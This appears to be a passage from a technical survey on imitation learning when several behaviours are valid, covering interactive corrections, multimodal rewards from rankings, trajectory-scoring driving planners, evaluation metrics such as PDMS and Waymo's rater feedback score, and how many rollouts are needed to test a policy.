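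Takeovers can avoid conflicts between valid strategies, because the teacher is supposed to leave the robot alone whenever it does well enough, even if the teacher would have acted differently. A teacher who prefers to pass on the left then has no reason to correct a safe pass on the right.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model when people intervene, and use this model to learn both from interventions and from the times when people don't intervene. They report learning a policy from a handful of interventions.

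In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021), the teacher can press a button to exclude a stretch of actions from training if its mistakes are too hard to correct well. Of the remaining actions, uncorrected ones have a weight of 1, and corrected ones have a weight equal to the ratio of uncorrected to corrected samples. If a tenth of the samples are corrections, each correction has a weight of 9. This stops the many uncorrected samples from outweighing the corrections, but it also multiplies the effect of a bad correction by nine.

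### Relative corrections and why they go stale

It is often easier to say "further left" than to give the right command. COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) learns from such relative corrections. If the robot took action aʳ and the teacher indicates a direction h, the method stores the target

aʰ = aʳ + e · h

where e is a small fixed step. It then trains the policy towards aʰ with squared error.

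The target stored after a correction is better than what the robot just did, but it usually isn't the right action. Suppose the right command at the obstacle is −0.5 and the step is 0.1. The robot steers 0, the teacher says "left", and the method stores −0.1. Later the robot steers −0.4, the teacher says "left" again, and the method stores −0.5. Squared-error training on both targets gives their average, −0.3, which is worse than the −0.4 the robot had already reached. The teacher was right both times, but by the second correction the first target was worse than the robot's own action.

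The damage builds up. If the policy always outputs the average of its stored targets and the teacher keeps saying "left", then after n corrections it steers

−0.1 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

It takes 83 corrections to reach −0.5. Using only the latest target, it would take five.

One version of COACH therefore keeps only recent corrections, but Li and colleagues note that the policy then overfits to recent attempts. A later version trains a second network to predict how the teacher would correct any action, so it can calculate a new target from the policy's current action instead of reusing the target from an old correction. How well this works depends on how accurately the network predicts the teacher's corrections.

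Update frequency also affects the teacher. When the policy updates after every correction, the teacher can see how the robot interpreted each one. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that batch updates make it unclear which correction caused a change.

### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

Li and colleagues' method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), keeps old corrections but infers less from them, using each one to define a set of acceptable actions. Counter-BC also replaces a recorded action with a set, but unlike CLIC, it does not use the action that the teacher rejected.

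The simplest set contains every action at least as close to the corrected action as to the rejected one:

A = {a : ‖a − aʳ‖ ≥ ‖a − aʰ‖}

The boundary lies halfway between the original and corrected actions, so correcting 0 to −0.1 gives the set "at most −0.05", and correcting −0.4 to −0.5 gives "at most −0.45". An action of −0.5 belongs to both sets, so the corrections no longer conflict. The overlap also contains −1, which only a later "right" correction can exclude.

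When an action consists of many numbers, half of all possible actions is a very large set. CLIC-Half narrows it to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. Its tip lies at (1 − ε)·aʳ + ε·aʰ, where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. If the teacher gives an actual action instead of a direction, CLIC-Circular can use a ball around it:

A = {a : ‖a − aʰ‖ ≤ (1 − ε) · ‖aʳ − aʰ‖}

With ε = 0.5, a correction from 0 to −0.5 allows any action between −0.75 and −0.25. As ε approaches 1, the ball of allowed actions shrinks to the corrected action, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

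#### The loss

CLIC trains the policy to put its probability inside the set:

loss = −log π(a ∈ A | s)

In practice, the set has a soft edge. For the halfway rule, each action gets the weight

w(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(‖a − aʳ‖ − ‖a − aʰ‖) / T))

where a smaller T makes the edge sharper. Multiplying the policy's current probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a target distribution. Training then reduces the KL divergence between this target and the policy.

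Suppose the policy gives −0.5, 0 and +0.5 a probability of one third each, and the teacher corrects 0 to −0.1. With T = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 for −0.5 and 0.27 for each of the others. This raises the target probability of −0.5 to 58%, and applying the same correction again would raise it to 79%. Starting from the current policy matters because a set may contain bad actions. When Li and colleagues instead treated all actions in the set as equally likely, success fell considerably.

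#### When the sets lead to the right action

Li and colleagues prove that the overlap of the sets at one observation shrinks to good actions only, under three conditions:

- The policy always gives some probability to the current overlap.
- Whenever the policy takes a bad action, there is some chance that the teacher corrects it.
- Every set contains at least one good action.

Any bad action left in the overlap would eventually come up and get corrected, and a correction always excludes the action that prompted it.

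The proof covers tasks with a single mode. Even for these tasks, the sets must share a good action, which the third condition guarantees only if there is exactly one good action. A robot also rarely gets the same observation twice, so in practice the network has to generalize each correction to similar observations.

A large step can also break the third condition. If the robot steers at −0.48 and a "left" correction with a step of 0.1 produces a target of −0.58, the halfway rule requires an action of at most −0.53, which excludes the right answer. Moving the boundary closer to the robot's action helps, and so does using a teacher who ignores small errors. Li and colleagues' simulated teacher corrected only actions more than 0.2 from its own.

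#### Results

The table adds CLIC and two more kinds of feedback to the earlier comparison of policies under noisy corrections, on the same four simulated tasks. Partial feedback was tested on one task, in which the teacher corrected only one of two robot arms at a time.

| Feedback | CLIC-Half | CLIC-Circular | Diffusion | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 95% | 97% | 96% | 78% |
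| Random errors | 91% | 94% | 34% | 17% |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 88% | 96% | 30% | 28% |
| Direction only | 93% | 0% | 2% | 39% |
| One arm at a time | 99% | 92% | 90% | 69% |

These averages are calculated from the individual task results, and some differ from the averages Li and colleagues print. For rotated corrections, diffusion averages 30% and the energy-based policy 32%, but the printed averages are 40% and 43%. With random errors, the energy-based policy averages 20%, but the printed average is 27%.

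CLIC's gains are large when the teacher is inaccurate and small otherwise. The regression figure for direction-only feedback comes from the version of COACH that predicts the teacher's responses. CLIC-Circular fails with this feedback because its balls are in the wrong place. For a correction from 0 to −0.1, the ball runs from −0.15 to −0.05, so it excludes −0.5, which it should contain.

A diffusion policy designed for corrupted data did better than ordinary diffusion, scoring 79% under random errors and 71% under rotated corrections. It still did worse than CLIC, even though Li and colleagues gave it access to the true actions to describe the corruption.

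The engineer needs a rough idea of how teachers err. Li and colleagues used a cone 30 degrees wide for accurate and direction-only feedback and one 100 degrees wide for noisy and partial feedback. When corrections were off by 45 degrees, success on one task fell if the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, since it could then exclude the right action. With accurate corrections, success fell if the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because the sets then contained too little information.

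Simply ranking the teacher's action above the robot's may be too weak. PVP, which does this with an energy-based policy, reached 44% on Push-T and never succeeded on the other three tasks, even with accurate corrections. Yet *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a later version of PVP, each within 15 minutes. Those robots may be easier to teach this way because driving and walking commands have fewer numbers than arm movements.

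CLIC also worked with human teachers on a real arm. In the hardest version of a task where the arm pushed a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, it succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 30% for diffusion and 10% for an energy-based policy trained on the same data. The test used only ten starting positions. In a pouring task, the teacher first gave full actions, then switched to directions once the robot needed only small adjustments. The success rate reached 90% after 41 episodes.

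### When one teacher says left and another says right

Suppose the robot steers 0, straight at the obstacle, and one teacher says "left" while another says "right". With a step of 0.1, the set for "left" contains actions of at most −0.05, and the set for "right" contains actions of at least +0.05. No action belongs to both, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

The policy then has to keep both sets. If it gives probability p to the left-hand set and the rest to the right-hand one, the average loss over the two corrections is

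−½ · log p − ½ · log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = ½, so the policy should pass on each side half the time. An energy-based policy can represent this split, but a single Gaussian cannot. Li and colleagues' faster version of CLIC uses a Gaussian and penalises it when the rejected action is more probable than the corrected one. With these two corrections, its loss is lowest when the Gaussian's centre lies anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05, so the vehicle hits the obstacle.

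Li and colleagues' simulated tests used one scripted teacher at a time, so they do not measure how well CLIC works when teachers disagree. Each "left" correction also lowers the probability of passing on the right, which is also valid, and the balance between the two sides depends on both teachers giving corrections about equally often.

Much of this disagreement is avoidable. If the robot steers −0.3 and clips the obstacle, both teachers can agree that it should go further left, even if one of them would have gone right from the start. It therefore helps to tell teachers to correct the robot only when its action fails, not when they would simply have chosen a different one, and to push it towards the nearest action that works.

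### How noisy corrections slow learning

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) analyse corrections of any kind, from full actions to remarks such as "avoid doors". They assume that the teacher has a hidden cost c for each action. The learner never sees this cost, so it builds its own loss from each correction. The two main assumptions linking the loss to the cost are that the loss penalises mistakes at least as steeply as the cost does, and that each correction removes at least a fraction α of the avoidable cost.

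At the obstacle, let the cost be the distance from −0.5. A correction from 0 to −0.1 reduces the cost from 0.5 to 0.4, which is a fifth of the possible improvement, so α is 0.2. A perfect correction has an α of 1. Over T rounds, the robot's total extra cost compared with the teacher's best actions a*, known as its *regret*, is then at most

Σ [c(aₜ) − c(aₜ*)] ≤ (1/α) · O(√T)

O(√T) means the bound grows no faster than a constant times √T, so the average extra cost per round shrinks towards zero, even with poor corrections. But with an α of 0.2, the robot may need 25 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee as with perfect corrections. Nobody can measure α in practice, so the bound is useful for understanding how noise affects learning, but not for predicting training time.

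The proof also requires a policy that does well on nearly all the corrections at once. Stale targets violate this condition. If half of the stored targets are −0.1 and half are −0.5, the best single command has an average squared error of 0.04, however long training lasts. If the corrections are instead stored as the sets "at most −0.05" and "at most −0.45", a command of −0.5 satisfies all of them. If two teachers require commands on opposite sides, no single command satisfies both, so the guarantee fails again.

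Schmittle and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated model car in three houses, with a different programmed teacher in each. In the house where the teacher wanted to avoid doors, full actions, choices between two actions and rough hints all brought the cost close to zero. In the other two houses, learning stopped well short of that. They attribute this to the teacher correcting only mistakes above a threshold, which was too high for those tasks.

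### Rankings from people with different preferences

Teachers can also compare finished attempts instead of correcting them. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses these comparisons to learn several *reward functions*, formulas that score an attempt. In its example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves, and people disagree about which one to use.

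Comparing two attempts at a time can hide such a disagreement. Suppose half the people at the obstacle prefer left, then stopping, then right, and the other half prefer the reverse order. The vote on every pair of options is then evenly split, as if nobody had a preference. Full rankings show the difference, because only two of the six possible orders occur.

Myers and colleagues model each ranking as the work of one of M groups, without knowing which. If group m makes up a share αₘ of the answers and gives attempt i the reward Rₘ(i), the probability of ranking the attempts 1, 2, …, K in that order is

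Σₘ αₘ · Πᵢ exp(Rₘ(i)) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp(Rₘ(j))

Each factor is the probability of choosing attempt i as the best of those remaining. Rankings of six attempts are enough to identify two groups, but the known guarantee requires rankings of eight to identify three.

In simulations with two groups, a model with two reward functions improved as it received more rankings, but a model with only one did not. Myers and colleagues also tested a method for choosing the most informative attempts for people to rank. This method needed about 35% fewer rankings than random choice in a study where 24 people taught two goals in a moon-landing game, and about 10% fewer in a study with 26 people and the banana robot.

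The engineer has to set the number of groups in advance or try several. The robot still needs a policy that earns the learned rewards, and someone has to decide whose preference it should follow.

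## Driving where more than one route or manoeuvre is valid

At a junction a driver can turn or go straight on, and two careful drivers may pass the same parked van on different sides. An engineer can give the policy the chosen option as an input, or build a planner that compares several trajectories and picks one. Many driving systems do both, because a route specifies which way to go at the junction but not which side of the van to pass on.

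### Giving the policy the route

A camera image of a junction does not show where the driver wants to go, so the destination is hidden context. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, added it to the recordings. Their driver pressed a button before each junction to indicate left, right or straight on. Between junctions, the command was "continue". The policy receives the command c along with the observation s, and still trains on squared error:

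Σ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, cᵢ)‖²

The policy now learns a separate average for each command. Suppose a road ends at a T-junction where half the drivers steer −0.5 and half steer +0.5. Without commands, the policy steers 0 and drives off the far side of the road, but a command makes it turn left or right as instructed. At a crossroads with equal numbers of left turns, right turns and cars going straight on, a policy without commands also steers 0, which is valid there but means the vehicle never turns.

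Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks. The first processes the image, speed and command separately and then combines the results, but it is not forced to use the command. The second, called *branched*, has one shared part for the image and speed, followed by a separate set of output layers for each command. The command selects which set produces the action, so each set learns only from demonstrations given that command. Every training batch contained equal numbers of each command so that ordinary road-following would not outweigh the turns.

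The training data consisted of two hours of human driving in the CARLA simulator, and the tests covered 50 routes in the training town and 50 in a new town. An attempt counted as a success if the car reached its destination within the time limit.

| Input besides image and speed | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Direction of the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command, first network | 78% | 52% |
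| Command, branched network | 88% | 64% |

Most of this gain probably comes from the route information in the commands. A policy without commands reaches a destination a kilometre away only by luck, however well it drives. In the training town it drove further between infractions than the branched policy (5.76 km compared with 2.34 km), because it could take the easier road at each junction. The table therefore shows that commands make a cloned driver useful, but it doesn't measure how much harm averaging did. Giving a policy only the direction of the destination hardly helped, and that policy eventually left the road to take a shortcut.

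The demonstrations also needed examples of recovery. For 12 of the 120 minutes, software pushed the steering off course and the driver corrected it. The policy trained on the corrections but not on the pushes. Without those 12 minutes, success in the training town fell from 88% to 56%.

The branched network also worked better on a physical one-fifth-scale truck, on a course with 14 junctions. It missed no turns, while the first network missed 11%.

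### What a command leaves open

Commands of this kind are still in use. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo in which each scene comes with the command left, right or straight. The commands do not cover lane changes, swerves around objects or speed.

Drivers who pass the obstacle on the left and drivers who pass it on the right all have the same command, "straight", so if they split evenly, a regression policy still drives into the obstacle. Yielding has the same problem. Suppose half the drivers turning left wait for an oncoming car and half go first at 6 metres per second. The average is 3 metres per second, which puts the vehicle in the junction when the other car arrives.

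More detailed commands would help only if something could issue them. A navigation system has the route but no information about the van, so the policy has to make these choices itself.

### Scoring a fixed set of trajectories

Some planners choose a trajectory from a fixed list. To build the list, engineers cluster trajectories from many human drives and keep the cluster centres, often 8,192 of them. For each new scene, a network scores every trajectory on the list, and the vehicle follows the highest-scoring one. The output is always a complete trajectory from the list, so the planner cannot average a left pass with a right pass.

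The human drove only one trajectory in each recorded scene, but a simulator can test others. It moves the vehicle along each candidate while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. Passing on the left and passing on the right can then both receive the highest score, whereas ordinary imitation would count the one the human did not drive as an error.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, evaluates planners in a similar way. Its score, the PDMS, is

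100 · collision · road · (5 · gap + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. "Collision" is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, "road" is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, and "gap" is 1 if it never comes within a short time of a collision. A plan with a progress of 0.8 and 1 for every other term scores 92. If "collision" or "road" is 0, the score is 0.

A longer list of trajectories gives better plans but takes more computation. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lengthened an earlier planner's list in steps from 1,024 trajectories to 16,384. The planner's score on a later version of NAVSIM rose with each increase, from 85.0 to 87.4. At 32,768 trajectories, the graphics card ran out of memory.

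Their own planner, SparseDriveV2, avoids this by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories. The network first scores paths and speed profiles separately and keeps 20 of each. It then scores the 400 remaining combinations in detail, since a sharp turn and a high speed may each look reasonable alone but not together. SparseDriveV2 reached a PDMS of 92.0. On Bench2Drive, where the planner drives 220 simulated routes and its actions change what it sees next, it completed 70% of them successfully.

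The list can also include trajectories made for the current scene. The planner in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and three that it predicts by regression. If one of the three falls between two valid manoeuvres, the scorer can reject it.

The vehicle may be unable to follow a trajectory that looks good as planned. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, therefore simulates how the vehicle's controller would drive each of its 8,192 trajectories and trains the scorer on the results.

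### Refining candidates by diffusion

Diffusion can produce trajectories that are not on any predefined list, but it does not guarantee variety. In *DiffusionDriveV2*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 20 trajectories per scene from an ordinary diffusion planner and found them almost identical. The trajectories scored 0.1 on a scale where larger values mean greater differences between them.

An earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, keeps the options separate by starting from *anchors*, typical trajectories such as a left turn or a lane change. It adds a little noise to each anchor, then removes the noise in two steps, adapting the anchor to the scene. But each scene has only one human trajectory to learn from, so training corrects only the anchor closest to that trajectory and doesn't train the others to stay on the road. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises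 the trajectories produced from every anchor.

| Planner | Diversity | PDMS, best plan | PDMS, ten best plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 84.4 |

DiffusionDriveV2's reinforcement learning compares each trajectory only with others from the same anchor. Suppose left passes score 0.95 and right passes 0.90. If training compared them all with the overall average of 0.925, it would discourage every right pass, and the planner would end up passing only on the left. Within an anchor, training rewards trajectories that score above average, gives no reward to those below, and penalises only collisions. With a separate network choosing one plan per scene, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 91.2, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive.

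#### DriveSTA

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, tackle the shortage of examples directly. Their planner, DriveSTA, trains on alternatives to the recorded drive:

1. Bend the recorded trajectory smoothly, sideways and lengthwise, to make thousands of variants. Simulate each one against the recorded traffic.
2. Keep variants that score at least 95, pass extra safety checks and differ from one another by at least 25 cm on average. This leaves about 27 per scene.
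3. Train a network to propose 64 trajectories, and assign the variants to different proposals so that the proposals spread out.
4. Train a diffusion model to adjust each proposal towards a nearby variant.
5. Train a scorer to pick one of the adjusted trajectories.

The adjustment could bring averaging back. A proposal may have up to four variants nearby, and a model trained towards all of them with squared error would learn to output their average. Each update therefore uses only the variant closest to the model's current output.

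DriveSTA scored 95.1, the highest among the compared planners trained on NAVSIM data alone, and 95.6 with additional simulated scenes. These scores are slightly inflated because Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best checkpoint on the test scenes. DriveSTA's lead over SparseDriveV2 doesn't show that refining works better than a fixed list, because DriveSTA uses a different image network and also processes video. DiffusionDriveV2 and SparseDriveV2 share a small image network, and SparseDriveV2, which uses the fixed list, scored slightly higher.

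The main difficulty on this benchmark is now choosing a good trajectory from the proposals. Before refinement, the best of DriveSTA's 64 proposals scored 99.8 on average, but the one its scorer chose averaged 94.8.

In 55% of the scenes with variants, at least one variant outscored the human driver, but this does not mean the human drove badly. Where the human scored below 95, almost all the lost points were for making less progress, and the simulated traffic cannot react to a car that drives faster. The variants also stay fairly close to the recorded drive, so they may not include a different manoeuvre.

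HUGSIM is a harder test, a simulator in which each plan changes what the planner sees next. DriveSTA again had the best average among planners with similar training data, but it completed only 55% of the route on average.

#### Changing the choice from moment to moment

A planner that chooses again several times a second can switch between two good options, as ALVINN did at forks. The later version of NAVSIM measures whether successive plans agree. SparseDriveV2 scored 78.4 on this measure, while TransFuser, an older planner that regresses a single trajectory, scored 87.2 despite an overall score ten points lower. DiffusionDriveV2 also has several candidates but reached 91.0, so having several doesn't make switching inevitable. In the hardest test of DriveSTA, additional training data raised the overall score but reduced agreement between plans from 70.6 to 32.3. Rao and colleagues point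 out that their training scores each plan separately, so it doesn't reward sticking to a decision.

### Adding a regression loss to a diffusion policy

The planners above rely on a scorer, and training the scorer takes a simulator that can judge every candidate. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, use only the demonstrations. Their policy has an image network f that feeds two branches. One is an ordinary diffusion policy ε, which predicts the noise added to the teacher's action. The other, g, predicts the action itself by regression. Training minimises

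α · ‖g(f(s)) − a‖² + (1 − α) · ‖ε(f(s), noisy action, noise level) − noise‖²

After training, the regression branch g is discarded, and the diffusion branch produces all the actions. The regression branch learns the average action, which may be a bad one, but the vehicle never carries it out. The branch is there to train f, because predicting even an average action requires the network to find the road.

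They compared the policy with plain regression and plain diffusion on three tasks. In Claw, a small test of multimodal prediction, each image contains up to five toy shapes, and the policy has to output a point inside any one of them. The other two tasks take place in CARLA, where the policy sees a map-like view from above. The planned route is drawn on the map in only one of these two tasks.

| Task | Regression | Diffusion | Diffusion-2BC |
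|---|---|---|---|
| Claw, mean distance from nearest shape | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Route shown, share of time limit completed | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| No route, training town, mean distance | 124.9 | 51.9 | 304.7 |
| No route, new town, mean distance | 70.6 | 165.7 | 384.0 |

The distances without a route are in simulator units, not metres, and a drive ends at the first infraction.

On Claw, nearly all the improvement comes from diffusion. The regression branch reduces the remaining error by a tenth, measured on only seven test images. The score also doesn't reflect variety, so a policy that always picked the same shape would get a perfect 0.

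When the route is visible, few choices remain and regression does fairly well. Diffusion-2BC completed every test drive after 150 rounds of training, while plain diffusion needed 300.

#### Why plain diffusion did worse than regression

Without a route, plain diffusion drove less than half as far as regression in the training town. Its drives also varied widely in length. At some checkpoints, one ended after 4.5 units and another from the same starting point reached 365.

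Sampling actions at random is risky when one mistake ends the drive. If each action has a 1% chance of ending it, only 37% of drives last 100 actions. This policy also samples each action separately instead of sampling a whole chunk, so it can start a left turn and then sample an action from a right turn. The regression policy doesn't sample, and it repeated exactly the same drive every time.

But Diffusion-2BC also draws its actions at random, and it went furthest. Machado and Antonelo suggest that about 16,200 examples are too few for plain diffusion to learn both what matters in the image and how to remove noise from an action. The noise-removal loss trains the image network only indirectly, while the regression loss gives it a direct target. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by training the image network with regression before adding diffusion.

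The ranking of the two simpler methods isn't stable either. In the new town, plain diffusion went more than twice as far as regression.

#### How far the driving results go

A scripted controller produced all the CARLA demonstrations, so they contain no human tremor or delay. The modes arose because Machado and Antonelo removed the route from the policy's input. In a real car, a navigation system would supply the route.

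The test without a route used only two trained models per method, and each drove five times from one starting point. The distances for the training town come from the best of about 70 checkpoints. The evaluation also relaxed the rule against entering the wrong lane and switched off the checks for red lights and stop signs. The paper leaves driving in traffic for future work.

Distance driven is also a weak measure of whether a model can take different valid routes, because a model can add distance by repeating one route. At its best checkpoint in the new town, Diffusion-2BC mostly drove around the same loop. The clearest examples of it taking different routes came from other checkpoints, which Machado and Antonelo selected for illustration.

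The regression loss had a fixed weight of 0.3 in one CARLA test and a weight that fell from 1 towards 0.01 in the other, and nobody has yet compared these weightings systematically. Each decision took about 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.05 for regression. The extra branch adds nothing to the time per decision, so the idea is easy to try for anyone already training a diffusion policy, but the evidence for it is still limited.

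### Why distance to the recorded drive is a poor score

The usual way to test a planner on recordings is *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. ADE has the same weakness as squared-error training. Suppose an obstacle is in the centre of the lane and the human passed it by driving 1.5 metres left of centre. A plan that passes equally far on the right is 3 metres from the recorded position when level with the obstacle, while a plan that hits the obstacle is only 1.5 metres away and so gets the better score.

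More recordings do not fix this. If half the drivers pass on each side, always passing on the left has an average error of 1.5 metres, the same as driving into the obstacle.

Simulated scores such as the PDMS avoid this problem, but computing them requires knowing where every other road user is. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, which is hard to track. The PDMS also penalises leaving the drivable area, even when that is the safest way to avoid a crash.

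### Scoring against several rated trajectories

Waymo's alternative is the *rater feedback score*. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or debris on the road. For each test scene, trained raters pick the moment when the driver must decide what to do. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment, software reduces them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three that represent different behaviours. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a serious fault, such as a near miss or a late reaction, and 1 for a minor one, such as needless braking. At least one of the three must be good enough to count as safe.

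The score then compares the planner's trajectory with all three, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. For a trajectory with rating r, it is

r · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance between the plan and the rated trajectory, divided by a tolerance. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. It shrinks to half of that at walking pace. The calculation uses whichever direction gives the larger d. A plan within the tolerance gets the full rating, and one at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. The final score uses the best match among the three trajectories, averages the two times and never goes below 4.

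Passing on the left and passing on the right can therefore both score 10. In one of Waymo's examples, the raters rated staying in the lane and changing lanes. A plan that drove fast between those two paths got the minimum score of 4.

The score penalises driving between the two options less if they soon rejoin. Suppose raters give 10 to passing 1.5 metres to either side of an obstacle, and both trajectories are back in the middle of the lane after 5 seconds. At 11 metres per second, a plan that drives straight through the obstacle scores 3.2 at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds. Its average of 6.6 is lower than the score for either safe pass, but high for a collision.

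Among 19 entries on Waymo's leaderboard, the rater feedback score and average displacement error (ADE) agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs but a worse rater score than most entries. HMVLM ranked near the top on rater score, even though its ADE was higher than that of many entries.

The top scores on Waymo's hidden test are now close together. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report 8.135, the best published result as of October 2026. The ten best earlier methods score between 7.84 and 8.08. Seo and Joa's system adjusts how strongly reasoning influences the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a trajectory by flow.

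Three rated trajectories are still only a sample of what a good driver might do, so a safe plan that resembles none of them gets the same minimum score as a dangerous one. The test also scores a single plan without carrying it out, so it can't show whether the vehicle would stick to its choice a second later.

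## Testing whether the trained policy averages, chooses or varies

Finding out whether a policy keeps following the behaviour it chose requires running it, preferably many times from the same starting point. Error on held-out demonstrations is much easier to compute, but it can rank policies in the wrong order.

### Why a low prediction error can mislead

Suppose a recording at the obstacle has 300 steps, and the choice of side affects only three of them. A policy that outputs the average command has a squared error of 0.26 at those three steps and 0.01 at the others, or 0.0125 overall. A policy that always passes on the left has an overall error of 0.015. The averaging policy has the lower error even though it crashes, and the difference between the two errors is small enough to overlook.

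Prediction error can also mislead when modes are not the problem. Pan and colleagues compared it with success on the tool-hanging task:

| Network | Policy | Held-out error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Regression | 0.063 | 54% |
| U-Net | Flow, 1 step | 0.053 | 36% |
| U-Net | Flow, 9 steps | 0.053 | 58% |
| Transformer | Flow, 1 step | 0.093 | 6% |
| Transformer | Flow, 3 steps | 0.092 | 72% |
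| Diffusion transformer | Regression | 0.063 | 20% |
| Diffusion transformer | Flow, 9 steps | 0.080 | 76% |

With the transformer, taking three steps instead of one raised the flow policy's success rate from 6% to 72% but hardly changed its error. With the diffusion transformer, the flow policy had a higher error than the regression policy but succeeded almost four times as often.

Held-out error covers only situations the teachers reached, while a running policy drifts into others. It also weights deviations in every direction equally, although a peg a millimetre too far to the side may jam while one a millimetre behind schedule still goes in.

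### Checking whether actions stay plausible in unfamiliar situations

Pan and colleagues' alternative measures the policy's actions in situations slightly outside the data:

1. Take a recorded action, add a little random noise and execute it in the simulator. The robot ends up somewhere new but physically possible.
2. Record the action a that the policy predicts there.
3. Find the k most similar situations in the training data, and make their actions the columns of a matrix A.
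4. Calculate the distance from a to the nearest weighted combination of those actions:

min over c of ‖a − A·c‖

A small distance means that the policy's action resembles what the teachers did nearby. Flow and the two-step policy beat regression on this test.

However, the measure cannot detect mode averaging. The average of a left pass and a right pass is a weighted combination of the two, so a command that drives straight into the obstacle gets a perfect score of 0. A good score also doesn't guarantee success. Pan and colleagues tested a policy that averages the actions from the five most similar recorded situations. Its actions are always weighted combinations of recorded actions, but it succeeded in at most 12% of tool-hanging attempts.

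### Running the policy repeatedly from one starting point

A more direct test looks for each failure separately:

1. Choose several starting points just before a decision, using mode counts and the recordings to find them. For each one, write down which behaviours are valid and which actions would fall between them.
2. Put everything back in the same position before each rollout, and change only the policy's random numbers.
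3. Record whether the rollout succeeded, which behaviour the policy used, whether any action fell between behaviours, and whether the policy changed its choice partway.
4. Report the results separately for each starting point and each training run.

At the obstacle, commands between −0.2 and +0.2 can count as falling between the modes, since the teachers almost never steered there.

The table shows idealised results for 100 rollouts from one starting point. The policy in the last row picks a side at random five times and clears the obstacle only if all five choices agree. The chance of that is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%.

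| What the policy does | First command left | First command between | First command right | Changes sides | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses left | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Varies between rollouts | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Switches during a rollout | 50 | 0 | 50 | 94 | 6 |

The first command does not distinguish healthy variety from switching, and the path alone can also be misleading. A vehicle that alternates between commands of −0.5 and +0.5 travels roughly straight ahead, as if the policy had averaged, although a teacher might have given either command. It therefore helps to record both the commands and the path.

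If switching seems likely, the robot can carry out more of each action chunk before the policy predicts again. Datres and colleagues varied this on Push-T with policies that predict 30 actions at a time, and scored how well the block overlapped its target at the end. The flow policy scored 0.70 when the robot carried out two actions before the next prediction, 0.81 with five and 0.62 with all 30. Less random switching may explain part of the improvement from two to five, but not all of it, because regression makes no random choices and also improved, from 0.64 to 0.75. With all 30 actions, regression fell to 0.33, because the robot could no longer react to its own errors.

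Recording how each failure happened is also useful. In the tissue-grasping task, a policy that used flow to generate its latent code failed in four of 20 attempts but never grasped the sensitive area between the two safe regions. Its failures were missed or slow grasps, which better handling of modes would probably not have prevented. Another policy failed seven times and grasped the sensitive area in three of those attempts.

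Rollouts are slow on a real robot, so a faster first check is to sample a thousand actions from the policy for the same observation without executing them. Their distribution shows averaging and mode collapse for that observation, but not switching between behaviours later in a rollout.

### How many rollouts are enough

If a policy uses a behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent rollouts is

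1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that the policy uses 10% of the time, 28 rollouts give a chance of 94.8% and 29 give 95.3%. Rarer behaviours need many more:

| How often the policy uses the behaviour | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 29 rollouts contain no collision, the true collision rate could still be close to 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 rollouts without a collision. If a policy goes left in 20 attempts out of 20, its true rate of going right could still be as high as 14%.

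Seeing every behaviour takes more rollouts than seeing one. With 16 equally likely routes, about 90 rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing them all. Estimating how often the policy uses each behaviour also takes more data. After 100 rollouts, a measured share of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

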